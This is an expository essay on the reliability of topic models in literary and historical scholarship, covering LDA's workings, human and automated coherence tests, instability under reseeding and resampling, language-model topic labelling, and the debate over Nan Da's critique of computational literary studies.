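1. The user chooses the number of topics.
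2. The program assigns every word in every document to a topic at random.
3. It takes one word at a time and draws a new topic for it. A topic's chance is proportional to the number of other words in the document that currently belong to it, multiplied by the share of the topic that consists of this word. Small constants keep any chance from being exactly zero.
4. It goes through the whole corpus hundreds of times, until the groups settle.

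Suppose the word "bank" appears in a document that has 60 words assigned to a money topic and 30 to a river topic, and "bank" makes up 1% of the money topic and 0.5% of the river topic. Multiplying each word count by the matching percentage gives 0.6 for money and 0.15 for river, so the program assigns this "bank" to money with a probability of 80%.

The program lists each topic's words in order of probability and gives each topic's share of each document. Most people name a topic by looking at its first ten words or so. The program always returns as many topics as the user asked for, whether or not the corpus has that many themes. Because it starts randomly, another run gives somewhat different results.

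A topic can correspond to something real without being a theme. One of the topics that Goldstone and Underwood report in *What can topic models of PMLA teach us about the history of literary scholarship?* begins "che gli piu nel lo suo". These are common Italian words, which appear together wherever an article in PMLA, the journal of the Modern Language Association, contains a lot of Italian. The topic's decline shows that the journal has printed less Italian since the middle of the twentieth century.

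### Whalers in the Atlantic

Benjamin Schmidt, the historian who later disputed the surge in cognitive distortions, argued in *Words Alone* (2013) that scholars make two assumptions when they read a topic model. The first is that topics are coherent, meaning that the words in a topic have something in common. The second is that topics are stable, so that if a topic makes up 5% of an article from 1900 and 5% of one from 1980, it means essentially the same thing in both.

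Failures of either assumption are hard to see in a list of several thousand words, so Schmidt applied LDA to data he could plot on a map. He used about 11,000 voyages from American ships' logbooks that Matthew Maury had collected in the nineteenth century. He treated each voyage as a text and the ship's position each day, to a tenth of a degree, as one "word". This gave about 600,000 words, whose frequencies fell off much as they do in language.

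The model worked well with 25 topics. Six of them each matched a major whaling ground, and someone who knew the whaling trade could have used those six to pick out the whalers. With nine topics, one combined whaling in the western Pacific with the shipping route between the eastern United States and England. Seven of its ten most frequent points were on the Atlantic route and none were in the whaling grounds. Schmidt says he might have labelled it "transatlantic shipping" if he had looked only at the top ten. Judging by its top ten points, another topic seemed to cover the Gulf of Mexico, but it stretched from New York to Rio de Janeiro.

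The top ten points mislead because ships spend days at the same point in port, while a whaler at sea leaves scattered entries. If 3,000 points in the Pacific each take up 0.01% of a topic, together they make up 30% of it, though none is near the top ten. Topics made of real words also have long tails. In a 200-topic model of books that Charles Darwin read, Allen and Murdock needed 500 to 600 words to cover half of a typical topic's probability.

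Schmidt called this an extreme test. Positions are not language, and he thought other settings might have fixed the problem. So the nine-topic model shows only that the usual way of reading topics can completely miss when they combine unrelated things, not how often they do. He also worried that scholars who did notice an odd pairing would invent a reason for it, since it is easy to think of some connection between any two subjects.

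### One topic before and after 1959

To test stability, Schmidt returned to PMLA. He ran MALLET with 125 topics on the 3,500 longest articles, about half of the total. One topic began "grant state twain language foreign bs teachers", which sounds like education and national identity in nineteenth-century America. He used MALLET's record of which topic each word in each article belonged to to split this topic by date into two equal halves, divided at 1959.

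The most common words in the earlier half were "grant state bs ba teachers language", which seemed to concern land-grant universities. Those in the later half were "twain language mark clemens foreign", plainly about Mark Twain, whose real name was Samuel Clemens. "BS" and "BA", presumably the degrees, ranked third and fourth in the earlier half but 115th and 570th in the later half. Some coincidences may have helped to join the two subjects. For example, the program ignores capitals, so "grant" could come from "land-grant" or from Ulysses Grant, whose memoirs Twain helped to publish. A chart of this topic would have shown two unrelated subjects as a single line.

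Schmidt chose the example because it was one of the worst among about 70 English-language topics. He had also left MALLET on its default settings and used the first model it produced. Twelve randomly chosen topics showed milder shifts. A topic that seemed to be about Italy heavily featured the British Museum before 1924, and Dante and Petrarch afterwards.

The demonstration lacks a null model. Even if the journal's interests had never changed, a few long reports full of "BS" and "BA" would push those words to the top of whichever half contained them. Splitting the topic's articles into random halves many times would show how far the rankings move by chance alone. Chance seems unlikely to separate Twain from the land-grant colleges so neatly, but the comparison matters for cases where the difference is smaller.

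### A peak that moved with the window

A scholar can run into trouble with a topic model even without naming the topics. Scholars often measure the pace of cultural change by comparing the topic mixtures of earlier and later works, using all the topics at once. Underwood, in *Do topic models warp time?*, tried this on fiction from 1885 to 1984, with 750 works per decade and 10,000 randomly chosen words from each work. For every year, he compared each book from the two years before with each book from the two years after, and averaged the distances. Change seemed to peak around 1930, which would fit a theory about modernism.

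Then he built a new model for 1910 to 2009. The two models covered exactly the same books in the years they shared. But 1978, a slow year in the original model, became a peak of rapid change, and 1920 went from fast to slow. When he moved a hundred-year window across the period from 1810 to 2009 in 25-year steps, the curve rose towards the middle of every window.

Underwood found the same hump when he compared books published in the same year. This works as a negative control because no time passes between the books, and it shows that most of the hump had nothing to do with change. He suspects that the model divides material near the middle of a period more finely because there is more of it than at the edges, and that finer divisions make any two books look further apart. Averaging each year's books before measuring the distance removed the hump, and the five models then agreed very closely.

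### Asking people to find the intruder

Schmidt and Underwood each looked for particular faults. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) wanted to find out how often topics make sense to people in general. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, they designed two tests that other researchers still use. They fitted LDA and two related models to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, and paid eight online workers to do each task.

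In the word intrusion test, a worker sees a topic's five most probable words in random order, mixed with a sixth word that is improbable in that topic but common in another, and picks the one that doesn't belong. A random guess would be right one time in six, and for LDA the workers were right roughly 80% of the time. They easily found the intruder in a topic about painting. In another topic, seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, though the model had put it in the topic with words like "committee" and "legislation".

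The topic intrusion test checks whether topics fit documents. A worker reads an article's title and opening sentences and sees four topics, each represented by eight words. Three are the model's largest topics for the article, and the fourth, the intruder, is a random topic with a low share. If the worker picks topic j when the intruder is i, the score is log θᵢ − log θⱼ, where θ is a topic's estimated share of the article. The score is zero for a correct answer and becomes more negative as the share of the wrongly chosen topic increases. Workers' choices matched the model well on narrow subjects such as the Lindy Hop, a dance, and badly on the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

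Until then, developers had judged topic models mainly by how well they predicted the words in held-out articles. The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, was usually the best of the three by that measure but did worst in the tests with people. Across the models, better prediction tended to go with topics that made less sense, so a good score on held-out data is no evidence that a topic means anything.

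Chang and colleagues took their results as support for using topics to explore a collection, and 80% is encouraging for that purpose. But the word test covers only the top five words, so Schmidt's combination of whaling and Atlantic shipping would probably have passed it, and the Twain topic might have too if a worker had seen only one half of it.

### Scores that took the place of people

Having paid people judge topics is slow, so developers moved to automatic coherence scores. The usual one, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how much more often two of a topic's top words occur near each other than they would if unrelated. For words a and b, it is log[P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] divided by −log P(a,b), where each P is a frequency in a large reference corpus. Two unrelated words score 0, and two that always occur together score 1. If each word appears in 1 of every 1,000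 passages and both appear together in 1 of every 10,000, the score is 0.5.

In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) reviewed forty papers that introduced neural topic models. All forty reported more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had tested this systematically with human judges. They then compared LDA with two neural models, using fifty topics per model from Wikipedia and fifty from the *New York Times*. At least fifteen people judged each topic, either by picking out a word that didn't belong or by rating how well the words went together on a three-point scale.

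One neural model scored clearly highest on NPMI, an automated measure of topic coherence. In human evaluations, that model did better on the intrusion test, but LDA received better ratings. Across different versions of the automated scores, the correlation with human judgments ranged from 0.17 to 0.48. Hoyle and colleagues also drew pairs of random topic sets from the same pool and treated each set as if it came from a different model. Even for the best-performing scores, about a fifth of the significant differences between sets were not reflected in human judgments.

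Some of the topics on which people and the score disagreed most are instructive:

| Topic begins | NPMI | Mean rating (out of 3) | People who found the intruder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, new_york | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

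The first row comes from company earnings reports, whose abbreviations constantly appear together but mean little to most readers. Topics with unfamiliar words tended to score high.

The bedroom topic is a problem for the human test as well. Only 23% of people found its intruder, but the topic corresponds to something real, the newspaper's property listings. Someone who knew the newspaper would recognise it at once. In *Topic model or topic twaddle?*, Doogan and Buntine argue more broadly that the standard scores imitate human tests which are themselves unlike the way people use topic models. So neither kind of test settles whether a topic is real, because people can miss a genuine pattern or recognise a theme in ten words that misrepresent the rest of the topic.

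### Labels against reading

A topic model's word list becomes a claim about the corpus when someone labels it. According to *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), which asked users to judge topics and explain their reasons, people start from the words that stand out and adjust their interpretation to fit the others, rather than weighing the words by probability.

In *The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis*, Gillings and Hardie (2022) used MALLET to build two topic models of one corpus, one with very common words kept in and one with them removed. They labelled the topics first by glancing at the top words, which they call "eyeballing", and then by closely reading a sample of the texts. Eyeballing produced labels that were incomplete or wrong. Labels also depended a good deal on the analyst's specialist knowledge, and removing the common words changed the results drastically.

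Shadrova reports in *Topic models do not model topics* that, for twenty topics from a corpus of news articles, labels based on the word lists matched labels based on the texts only once, for wind farms in Scotland. One topic was "community" by its word list but "terrorism" by its texts, and another went from "farming and agriculture" to "environmentally-friendly shopping". The mismatches also include "wildlife" for "endangered or extinct wildlife", where the word-list label is merely too broad. One in twenty therefore understates the agreement, but a chart titled "community" that actually tracks terrorism would be a serious error even if it were the only one.

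### New seeds and missing documents

A topic model of an archive depends on which documents happen to be in it. Murdock, Zeng and Allen (2016), in *Towards Evaluation of Cultural-scale Claims in Light of Topic Model Sampling Effects*, asked how much the selection matters. They downloaded books on sculpture, the history of ethics, classes of labour and bridge engineering from the HathiTrust digital library. For each subject, they built several models of all the books, changing only the random seed, to show how much models differ when the data stay the same. Then they built models of random samples of the books. They repeated both steps with 20, 40, 60 and 80 topics.

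They compared two models by matching each topic in one to the nearest topic in the other. The distance was based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Pechenick and colleagues applied to decades of Google Books. Models of large samples typically differed from models of the full collection no more than the full models differed from each other. Models of small samples differed more, and the sample size a researcher would need varied with the subject and the number of topics. These results are reassuring only if the missing books are missing at random.

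In *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora*, Hecking and Leydesdorff (2018) studied 6,638 short accounts of the social impact of British research, which universities had submitted to a national assessment in 2014. Removing only 50 of them, less than 1%, could produce very different LDA topics, measured by how many top words the old and new topics shared. Principal component analysis, an older method that groups words by matrix algebra, was much more stable, and its largest distortion was smaller than LDA's smallest.

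Part of that contrast may come from the topic model's random start, which principal component analysis doesn't have. Hecking and Leydesdorff fixed the seed, but in a standard implementation, removing a document changes which random number goes to which word, so each trimmed corpus in effect gets a new random start. They also found that on repeated runs with eight topics, the top-ten lists varied while the underlying classification stayed significantly the same. A comparison with new seeds on the full corpus, like the one Murdock and colleagues made, would show how much of the damage came from removing documents.

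Hecking and Leydesdorff originally wanted to reproduce the topic model in the official report on these documents. The firm that had worked on it replied that this would be "practically impossible" because the original text differed from the published version, the random seed might be unknown, and the researcher responsible had left.

The US National Science Foundation had a 1,000-topic model of 170,000 grants, and an evaluation based on it classed 89% of the awards in the social and behavioural sciences as interdisciplinary. Leydesdorff and a colleague asked whether the model had produced this result by mixing the vocabularies of different disciplines. If it had, the result is an artifact of the modelling, and it could have influenced how the US government spends its research money.

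### Can anyone validate a topic model?

Shadrova, a linguist at Humboldt University in Berlin, thinks tuning and better scores can't solve these problems. When a shop uses a topic model to recommend products, it can see whether customers buy more. A historian looking for themes in texts has no such test, because the themes are themselves the result.

Part of her argument is that a researcher who tries five different numbers of topics and could start from any of 10,000 words faces 50,000 potentially different models. Comparing 50 of them by hand would mean 1,225 pairs and would leave 99.9% of the models unexamined. This arithmetic is less damaging than it sounds, because LDA doesn't start from a single word, so 50,000 is not a real count. What matters is how much the models differ, and a small sample can be enough to estimate that, just as a poll can estimate public opinion while leaving out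 more than 99.9% of voters.

Goldstone and Underwood each built several topic models of the journal *PMLA*. Rerunning a model with the same number of topics changed little, but changing the number could make the results look substantially different. Underwood's 150-topic model had a topic about structure in literature that had no exact counterpart in Goldstone's 100-topic model. The article that best represented that topic, a letter about the structure of *Wuthering Heights*, fell mainly under three other topics in Goldstone's model. They compare this to cutting one picture into 100 or 150 jigsaw pieces. They advise surveying the whole model, because one topic may decline while a very similar one rises.

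They go further and say that different models of the same corpus can't support interpretations that absolutely conflict, which seems too strong. In Underwood's later work on fiction, two models of the same books gave opposite results on whether 1978 was a year of rapid or slow change. The underlying word counts were compatible, but the conclusions a historian would have published were not. He resolved the conflict by finding a fault in the measure, which he noticed only because he had built more than one model.

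Shadrova's deeper objection is that words alone don't determine a theme. A literary scholar might say that "The King died and then the Queen died" is about grief, while a social scientist might say it is about royalty, depending on what each is studying. Words that often occur together may form a theme, but there is no linguistic reason why they must, or why a sharper statistical boundary should make a better theme. She warns that this leaves readers open to apophenia, the tendency to see meaningful patterns in random items.

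Allen and Murdock accept much of this, but they look for something different in a topic, which they would rather call a "context". In an 80-topic model of 881 letters by Thomas Jefferson, one topic began "honor, respect, obedient, humble, servant". Many scholars would discard it as junk because it isn't a subject. But it was strongest in Jefferson's letters to diplomats, especially the British envoy, so it reflects a real situation in which he wrote. Discarding such topics is common, and it can make a model look more meaningful than it is. Allen and Murdock cite a study of the journal *Philosophy of Science* that set aside 47 of its 200 topics as jargon.

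Their work on Darwin doesn't require anyone to name a topic. They modelled 665 non-fiction books that he read between 1837 and 1860, and measured how far each book's topic mixture p departed from an earlier mixture q, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) over all topics. The pattern of his choices shifted as he moved from the notes of his *Beagle* voyage to barnacles and then to *On the Origin of Species*, and the dates of those projects come from outside the model. Another piece of outside evidence is an 1858 letter in which Darwin remarked how closely an essay by Alfred Russel Wallace matched his own 1842 sketch. In preliminary results, the model also placed Wallace's essay nearer to Darwin's early essays than to the *Origin*.

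This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can validate a topic model, at least when a scholar has a record like Darwin's. But a reviewer suspected that Allen and Murdock had picked their measure because it gave the results they wanted. They replied that they chose it because cognitive scientists commonly use it.

Many historians want to chart a named theme, but a topic's name may not cover everything the program counts. Shadrova gives the example of a topic whose first nine words are similar to "news" and "journalist", with "cat" in tenth place and "food", "bed" and "dog" just below. A reader would call it "media", but the program estimates the topic's share from all its words, including those in passages about pet food. Allen and Murdock avoid this problem rather than solve it, by declining to interpret single topics. Goldstone and Underwood advise looking at neighbouring topics, but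 that doesn't solve it either.

The two sides are closer than Shadrova's title suggests. She would accept topic models as part of a larger argument that also draws on other methods and human ratings. The political scientists Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart, whom Hecking and Leydesdorff cite on validity, argued in 2013 that no method of automated text analysis is best for every purpose and that researchers must validate each application. If a model works for finding articles about whaling, researchers still need to test whether it can measure how interest in whaling changed.

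### Checking a topic before charting it

Taken together, the demonstrations and tests suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to claim that a theme rose or fell:

1. Read far down the word list, until the words cover at least half of the topic's probability. Look at which documents supply them.
2. Split the topic's words by date, and again by source, such as newspaper or publisher. Compare the rankings in the two parts with those from random splits of the same documents.
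3. Refit the model with several new seeds, then with fewer topics and with more. Match topics by all their word probabilities, and check neighbouring topics for a trend in the opposite direction.
4. Read documents from every period, including some where the topic's share is modest. The documents with the highest shares are the likeliest to fit the label. The readers should decide what each passage is about before they see the word list.
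5. Chart a few of the theme's own words directly. Schmidt recommends this partly because anyone who knows the subject can then argue with the result.

Reading passages can correct a trend as well as confirm it. Suppose a topic called "public health" grows from 2% of a newspaper to 4%. Readers find that 90% of the early passages assigned to it concern public health, but only 45% of the late ones do. The corrected share is then 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% at the start and 0.04 × 0.45 = 1.8% at the end, so the rise disappears. Fifty randomly chosen passages per period would be enough to notice the drop from 90% to 45%, because the standard error of each percentage is at most about 7 percentage points. The corrected share leaves out public-health articles that the model assigned to other topics, which readers can look for in a random sample of the whole newspaper.

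Refitting the model can't expose a false trend that comes from the mix of documents. Splitting the documents by source is the step most likely to reveal one.

### When a language model names the themes

Researchers now also use language models to label topics and to judge whether topics make sense. Some replace LDA altogether with a language model that reads the documents and proposes themes in ordinary sentences.

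Using a language model to label topics changes the least. In *How humans and machines identify discourse topics*, Gillings and Jaworska (2025) had six researchers use four methods to find the topics in ten corporate sustainability reports, a corpus of 98,277 words. In one method, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 labelled ten lists of ten words from MALLET. A language model labelling a list this way has the same ten words as a person who eyeballs it. The ports from Schmidt's ship topic would give it no more indication of whaling than they gave him.

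Using a language model as the judge saves money but risks a circular test. Hoyle and colleagues worried that neural topic models score well on NPMI because the word representations inside them are mathematically close to what NPMI measures. A similar worry applies when one language model proposes themes and another, trained on much the same text, approves them. Researchers are still working out what to ask human judges. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues) introduces a task that tests whether people can tell a model's topics apart, which the word intrusion test doesn't measure directly.

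Having a language model read whole documents is a bigger improvement. The model uses word order, so it can usually tell a river bank from the Bank of England and notice a "not". It can also quote the passage supporting each theme assignment, so the fourth step of the procedure takes much less work. But the number and breadth of the themes still depend on what the user asks for, and a theme called "education" can drift from land-grant colleges to something else, just as an LDA topic can. Language models also make errors as annotators.

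An LDA topic that makes no sense often looks like nonsense, which warns the reader. That warning may disappear when a language model names the themes, because it can write a sensible-sounding name for almost any pile of documents. An easy test is to shuffle the documents among the themes at random, ask the model to name the shuffled piles, and see whether readers can tell those names from the real ones.

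## When does an interpretation claim more than the pattern supports?

Naming a pile of documents is a small interpretation, and scholars usually go on to larger ones. Suppose a program finds that an author's early and late novels use common words at different rates, and a critic concludes that fame changed the author's style. That conclusion contains three claims:

1. The pattern exists. The two groups of novels really do differ in their word rates.
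2. The pattern measures a concept. The difference in word rates is a difference in style.
3. The concept explains something in history or culture. The style changed because the author became famous.

Each claim needs its own evidence, but a sentence like "fame changed her style" makes all three at once, so good evidence for the pattern can seem to support the explanation too. Dobson (2021), in *Interpretable Outputs*, uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term "warrant" for the usually unstated assumption that links evidence to a claim, and wants scholars to state their warrants. One warrant here would be that only style affects how often a novelist uses common words.

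### Two Sue Graftons

In *Computing Criticism*, Algee-Hewitt makes an argument of this kind about a real author. He plotted 518 works of detective fiction by 25 authors according to how often the 200 most common words appear in each work. Authors use such words at characteristic rates, so most authors' novels cluster together on the plot. Sue Grafton's alphabet series split into two clusters, one running from *A Is for Alibi* to *F Is for Fugitive* and the other from *G Is for Gumshoe* to *N Is for Noose*. *F Is for Fugitive* was her first novel to reach the *New York Times* bestseller list. Algee-Hewitt concludes that the plot separates the books Grafton wrote before she had a bestseller from those she wrote after, and points to the changes in marketing, editing and her own attention to the series that came with success.

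The evidence that something changed is good. There are 3,003 ways to sort fourteen novels into a group of six and a group of eight, and only two separate the earlier novels from the later ones, so chance is a poor explanation. It is less clear that the change was sudden. Algee-Hewitt reports that the two clusters persist across different word sets and models, but that other settings can, with difficulty, merge them. His plotting method, t-SNE, is designed mainly to keep near neighbours close, and it can show a gap where the change was gradual.

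It is harder to say what the clusters measure. Following Michel Foucault, Algee-Hewitt treats an author as a label that groups texts, so he doesn't read the clusters as a trace of Grafton's mind. He proposes that for the computer an author is a set of word frequencies that makes texts cluster. By that definition, Grafton becomes two authors as soon as her novels form two clusters, and no evidence could show otherwise. A critic who means style in the ordinary sense has more to prove, because the rates of common words also depend on how much dialogue a novel contains and on where the digital text came from. If the early files were scans of paperbacks and the later ones were e-books, differences in how they handled contractions could help split the series.

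The explanation for the break has the least support. A series of fourteen novels can break in thirteen places, so if someone had named the bestseller list in advance, a random break would have had a 1/13 chance, or about 8%, of matching it. Nobody did, and Algee-Hewitt says that his interpretations did not start as hypotheses. If the break had come somewhere else, a new editor, a new publisher or a major prize could have explained it equally well. With four such events after four different books, a random break would match one of them 31% of the time.

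Ed McBain's novels fall into three clusters on the same plot. To explain this, Algee-Hewitt points to the author's tangled identity, since McBain was one of several names Salvatore Lombino used. This differs from the explanation given for the other author with a broken cluster, and it has an obvious difficulty, because the books in all three clusters appeared under the name McBain.

### Stories that fit afterwards

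Shadrova thinks topic models invite apophenia, such as seeing animals in clouds, and confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer patterns that fit what one already believes. She compares a topic model to the drawing that viewers can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The drawing is ambiguous because it is only an outline, and adding fur or feathers would show which animal it is. A topic model also reduces a text to an outline, which can be ambiguous even if the text was not.

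An explanation devised after seeing a result can be wrong even when the pattern is real. Schmidt, for example, nearly labelled a mixture of whaling and Atlantic shipping "transatlantic shipping". A scholar sees the result, thinks of possible causes and keeps the one that fits. AI agents can do this too, and then defend a wrong mechanism for a real result.

A researcher's expectations can also influence the result before anyone starts to explain it. Shadrova notes that the usual advice is to try different numbers of topics until the result looks coherent. Suppose a historian expects a theme to rise, each new model is equally likely to show a rise or a fall, and the historian stops at the first rise. The chance of finding a rise within five models is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Real models of the same corpus tend to agree with each other more than coin tosses do, so the real chance is lower, but it stays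 above 50% as long as the models sometimes disagree. Readers see only the final model, so its agreement with the historian's theory looks like independent support.

Choosing the most sensible-looking model without checking the trend is less blatant but has a similar effect. What looks sensible depends on what the historian already knows, so a real but unfamiliar theme may look like junk, and the historian may keep changing the settings until it disappears.

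In *Parliament's Debates about Infrastructure*, an annotated version of her article, the historian Jo Guldi is unusually frank about using her expectations to judge results. She fitted 500 topics to British parliamentary debates from 1803 to 1911. Most matched history she already knew, such as the corn laws and the Crimean War, and she took this as a sign of success. She cites a rule of thumb that 80% of a good experiment's results should look familiar and no more than 20% should be surprising.

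This is a reasonable check on the software, since a model of Victorian debates that missed the railways would be useless. But success on the familiar 80% is weak evidence for the surprising 20%. Guldi's most surprising result was that Ireland's Shannon ranked above the Thames in a topic about rivers. The published word list contains both "thame" and "thames", apparently because the program that trims words to their stems treated the name inconsistently. Combined, the two entries would probably outrank "shannon". Parliament did argue about draining the Shannon, and the topic drew attention to a little-documented episode, but the river's rank above the Thames may be an artifact of the trimming.

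### Da's case against computational literary studies

Da (2019), in *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies*, argued that the field's problems go far beyond individual mistakes. She claimed that its results are either obvious or not robust, and that the nature of literary data makes this hard to overcome. She examined fourteen publications and re-analysed the data from some of them. Several of the scholars she criticised replied in *Computational Literary Studies* (2019), an online forum run by Critical Inquiry, which had published her essay.

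One of her targets was a model by Hoyt Long and Richard Jean So that separates stream-of-consciousness passages from realist fiction. It combines several features of language, and the most distinctive is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. Da removed a standard list of very common words and recalculated the ratio, and the link with stream of consciousness disappeared. (Without "the", the cat sentence scores 1.)

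Long and So answered in the Critical Inquiry forum that the ratio with common words and the ratio without them are two separate features. They had included both and had already found the second of little use. They also said Da should have put her version into the full model and checked whether the model's accuracy fell. Da replied that most of the model's power came from this one feature, so it was fair to test it alone.

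Long and So are right that Da did not show that their model fails. But her test does affect how to interpret it. If removing the common words makes the difference disappear, then the difference depends heavily on how passages use words like "the" and "he", and a critic shouldn't describe it simply as a richer vocabulary.

Da tested Long and So's haiku classifier on English translations of Chinese couplets and on Japanese poems older than the haiku, and it misclassified them as haiku. Long and So objected that the comparison ignored the history of the English haiku, which they had described at length. But a classifier can be good at telling haiku from the other poems in its corpus and still mostly detect short poems with certain keywords. Da's result limits what we can say the classifier measures, but it doesn't change the classifier's accuracy on the original corpus.

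Da was wrong on other points. She wrote that Ted Underwood, in a study of genres, should have compared detective novels with other fiction of the same date. He had done so, and she conceded this in the forum. She still made a narrower objection. Franco Moretti's theory that genres come and go with generations uses a different definition of genre, so Underwood couldn't refute it by defining a genre by the consistency of about 10,000 common words. This is a fair complaint about the concept being measured, and it doesn't depend on her mistake about dates.

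Da also withdrew her claim that statistics assumes there is no difference 95% of the time. Andrew Piper, whose work she had also criticized, made a different mistake when he corrected her. He wrote that researchers who find a difference at the 5% threshold will be wrong 5% of the time. But suppose they test 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. If the test detects 8 of the true ones and wrongly flags 5% of the 90 false ones, or 4.5 on average, then 36% of the findings are wrong.

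Schmidt (2019), in *A computational critique of a computational critique of computational critique*, checked several of Da's re-analyses. One concerned Matthew Jockers and Gabi Kirilloff's study of the verbs used for men and women in novels, which Da had accused of presenting a null result as a finding. Schmidt ran a test that corrects for looking at many words at once and found that 81% of the words differed significantly. Da had called the differences very low, at 0.031% to 0.307%, but Schmidt couldn't tell what those percentages measured. If they are percentage points, the contrast could still be large. A verb that makes up 0.04% of women's verbs and 0.01% of men's differs by only 0.03 points but is four times as common for women.

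Da said that Piper should have rescaled his word frequencies before analysing Augustine's *Confessions*, but the textbook she cited leaves that choice to the researcher. When Schmidt ran the analysis with her scaling, he wrote that the plot looked more or less like Piper's, then joked that maybe it looked completely different. Nobody had said beforehand what would count as a match.

Da's claim that topic models are unstable held up better than the test she used to support it. She removed 1% of the documents behind Goldstone and Underwood's model and found that the topics changed. Schmidt objected that this was not a replication, because she had used different software without the original's tuning. But Hecking and Leydesdorff had found similar instability, and Shadrova cites a study in which adding ten texts to more than 3,000 German constitutional court decisions changed the topics massively.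 Underwood replied that everyone Da cited already knew that topics vary and had discussed how to interpret them.

None of this supports Da's verdict on the whole field. Piper pointed out that a well-known replication project in psychology took 100 studies from three journals in a single year, while Da gave no clear rule for choosing her fourteen. *On the perceived complexity of literature. A response to Nan Z. Da* (Jannidis, 2019) counts eight replications, compared with more than 3,400 entries in a bibliography of the field. Da also did not condemn everything she read. Martin Eve reports in *digital ways of looking* (2019) that she called his work an exemplary case because he used only the statistical tools he needed.

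Jannidis argues that even if all the studies had been wrong, it wouldn't follow that we can't learn anything about literature from numbers. An indicator doesn't have to capture everything about the thing it indicates. A blood-pressure cuff registers only oscillations, but that is enough to test a drug. Word frequencies separate romance from science fiction very reliably, so they may be enough to chart how common each genre was, but perhaps not to show how each portrays women. Da (2020) answered in *Critical Response III. On EDA, Complexity, and Redundancy* that the field's measures of character, metaphor and complexity are not good proxies. Jannidis's argument still seems right in general, because whether a proxy is good enough depends on the question, but each study needs evidence that its own proxy works.

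Stanley Fish, the literary theorist who wrote the forum's afterword, didn't think evidence was necessary. Barrett (2025) reports in *Unjust Readings* that Fish wrote he knew in advance such computational analyses would fail. That position is as protected from the data as the view of a historian who keeps refitting a model until the results support it. Barrett replies that computational work at least exposes hidden choices. For example, to calculate how much of Fish's afterword is argument, someone has to decide whether a quotation counts as argument.

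### Exploration and what happens to it

Much of the quarrel was about whether these studies tested anything. Algee-Hewitt told the Critical Inquiry forum that Da had judged exploratory work by the rules for confirming hypotheses. Researchers doing exploratory work, which the statistician John Tukey championed, start without a hypothesis and look through data to find one. Algee-Hewitt and Piper had rearranged a corpus around the language of Goethe's *Werther* to prompt new readings, and Algee-Hewitt considered such an arrangement neither right nor wrong. Underwood likewise said that humanists mostly use topic models to explore.

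Da answered that interpreting numbers always requires statistics, and that a tool too weak to detect something is no use for exploring it either. This is a good point about tools that find nothing, but it is less convincing about a tool that turns up many leads, some of them false, as long as somebody checks the leads.

Shadrova finds that humanists publish topic models as "exploratory" evidence and that later studies seldom confirm or refute them, so readers come to treat the results as knowledge. Many topic-model studies have reported that the subjects in their corpus became more diverse over time. But languages keep gaining words, and writers often use several competing terms for a new thing before they settle on one, so a model would tend to show growing diversity even if the subjects had not become more diverse. The studies she cites don't discuss this.

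Algee-Hewitt described a better outcome from his own career. He got the idea for an interpretation of James Thomson's poem *The Seasons* from a pattern of repeated language found by computer. In 2010 he presented the interpretation to senior scholars using only close reading, and the response was mostly positive. When he added the graph six months later, some of the audience thought he was undermining the whole field. The argument didn't need the graph, because he could support it with passages that anyone could read.

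The Grafton chapter bases a larger claim on its pattern, that "there are two Sue Graftons", which is a statement about an author and the book trade. Dobson separates playful transformations of texts, which nobody can prove wrong, from empirical claims, which need sound statistics. A scholar can do either, but a factual claim still needs sound statistics when the search that led to it is called exploratory. Jannidis, who defends exploration, quotes Tukey's remark that it "can never be the whole story" and admits that the field has not settled how to make sure its discoveries are valid.

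### The collection and the literary past

Katherine Bode, a literary scholar at the Australian National University, thought both sides were neglecting where the texts come from. She asked in the Critical Inquiry forum why scholars accept research built on Google Books, HathiTrust and similar platforms, which favour dominant literatures. She also quoted Underwood's description of debates about corpus construction as "well-intentioned red herrings". (Underwood, for his part, called her earlier criticism of his data exemplary.)

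A chart of the novels in a digitised collection describes the literary past only if publishing, collecting and scanning did not distort the trend. Bode proposes treating a dataset like a scholarly edition, whose editor documents where the texts come from and what is missing. Her book *A World of Fiction* (2018) applies this approach to about 10,000 novels and novellas from digitised nineteenth-century Australian newspapers. She found Aboriginal characters widely present in them, contrary to the prevailing view that colonial fiction left them out. Claims of absence are especially vulnerable to the choice of collection, since books outside it can refute them. Her corpus still leaves out fiction in newspapers that nobody digitised.

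Piper told the forum that Da's leap from fourteen publications to a whole field was typical of literary criticism, where scholars generalise from selective reading. In his book *Can We Be Wrong?* (2020), he used machine learning to find generalisations among tens of thousands of sentences from literary studies and other disciplines, and asked how scholars can move reliably from particular texts to broader beliefs.

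A critic who draws a conclusion about "the Victorian novel" from three novels is generalising to thousands of books from a far worse sample than HathiTrust's. But the critic can quote a passage that shows grief or irony, while someone counting words has to argue that the count measures either one. With both methods, a historical explanation needs further support.

### Saying what would count against it

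Shadrova wants researchers to describe, before they run the analysis, the words that would indicate a theme. She mentions a study in which a professor's history of a field matched the computer's clusters well, but the professor already knew the texts and interpreted the clusters afterwards.

Grafton's series makes it easy to make a prediction in advance, because she wrote eleven more alphabet novels after *N Is for Noose*. If success caused a single break in her style, those novels should group with G to N. If her style drifted steadily, they should move further away from that group. Whoever runs the test should also decide beforehand how close the later novels must be to count as part of the group.

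Rival explanations can be set against each other in the same way:

| Explanation of the split | What else should be true |
| --- | --- |
| Bestseller success | Other authors' series break after their first bestseller, and series without one stay together |
| Gradual change | The step from F to G is no larger than the steps between other neighbouring novels |
| Different source files | A second digital copy of the same novel can land in the other cluster |
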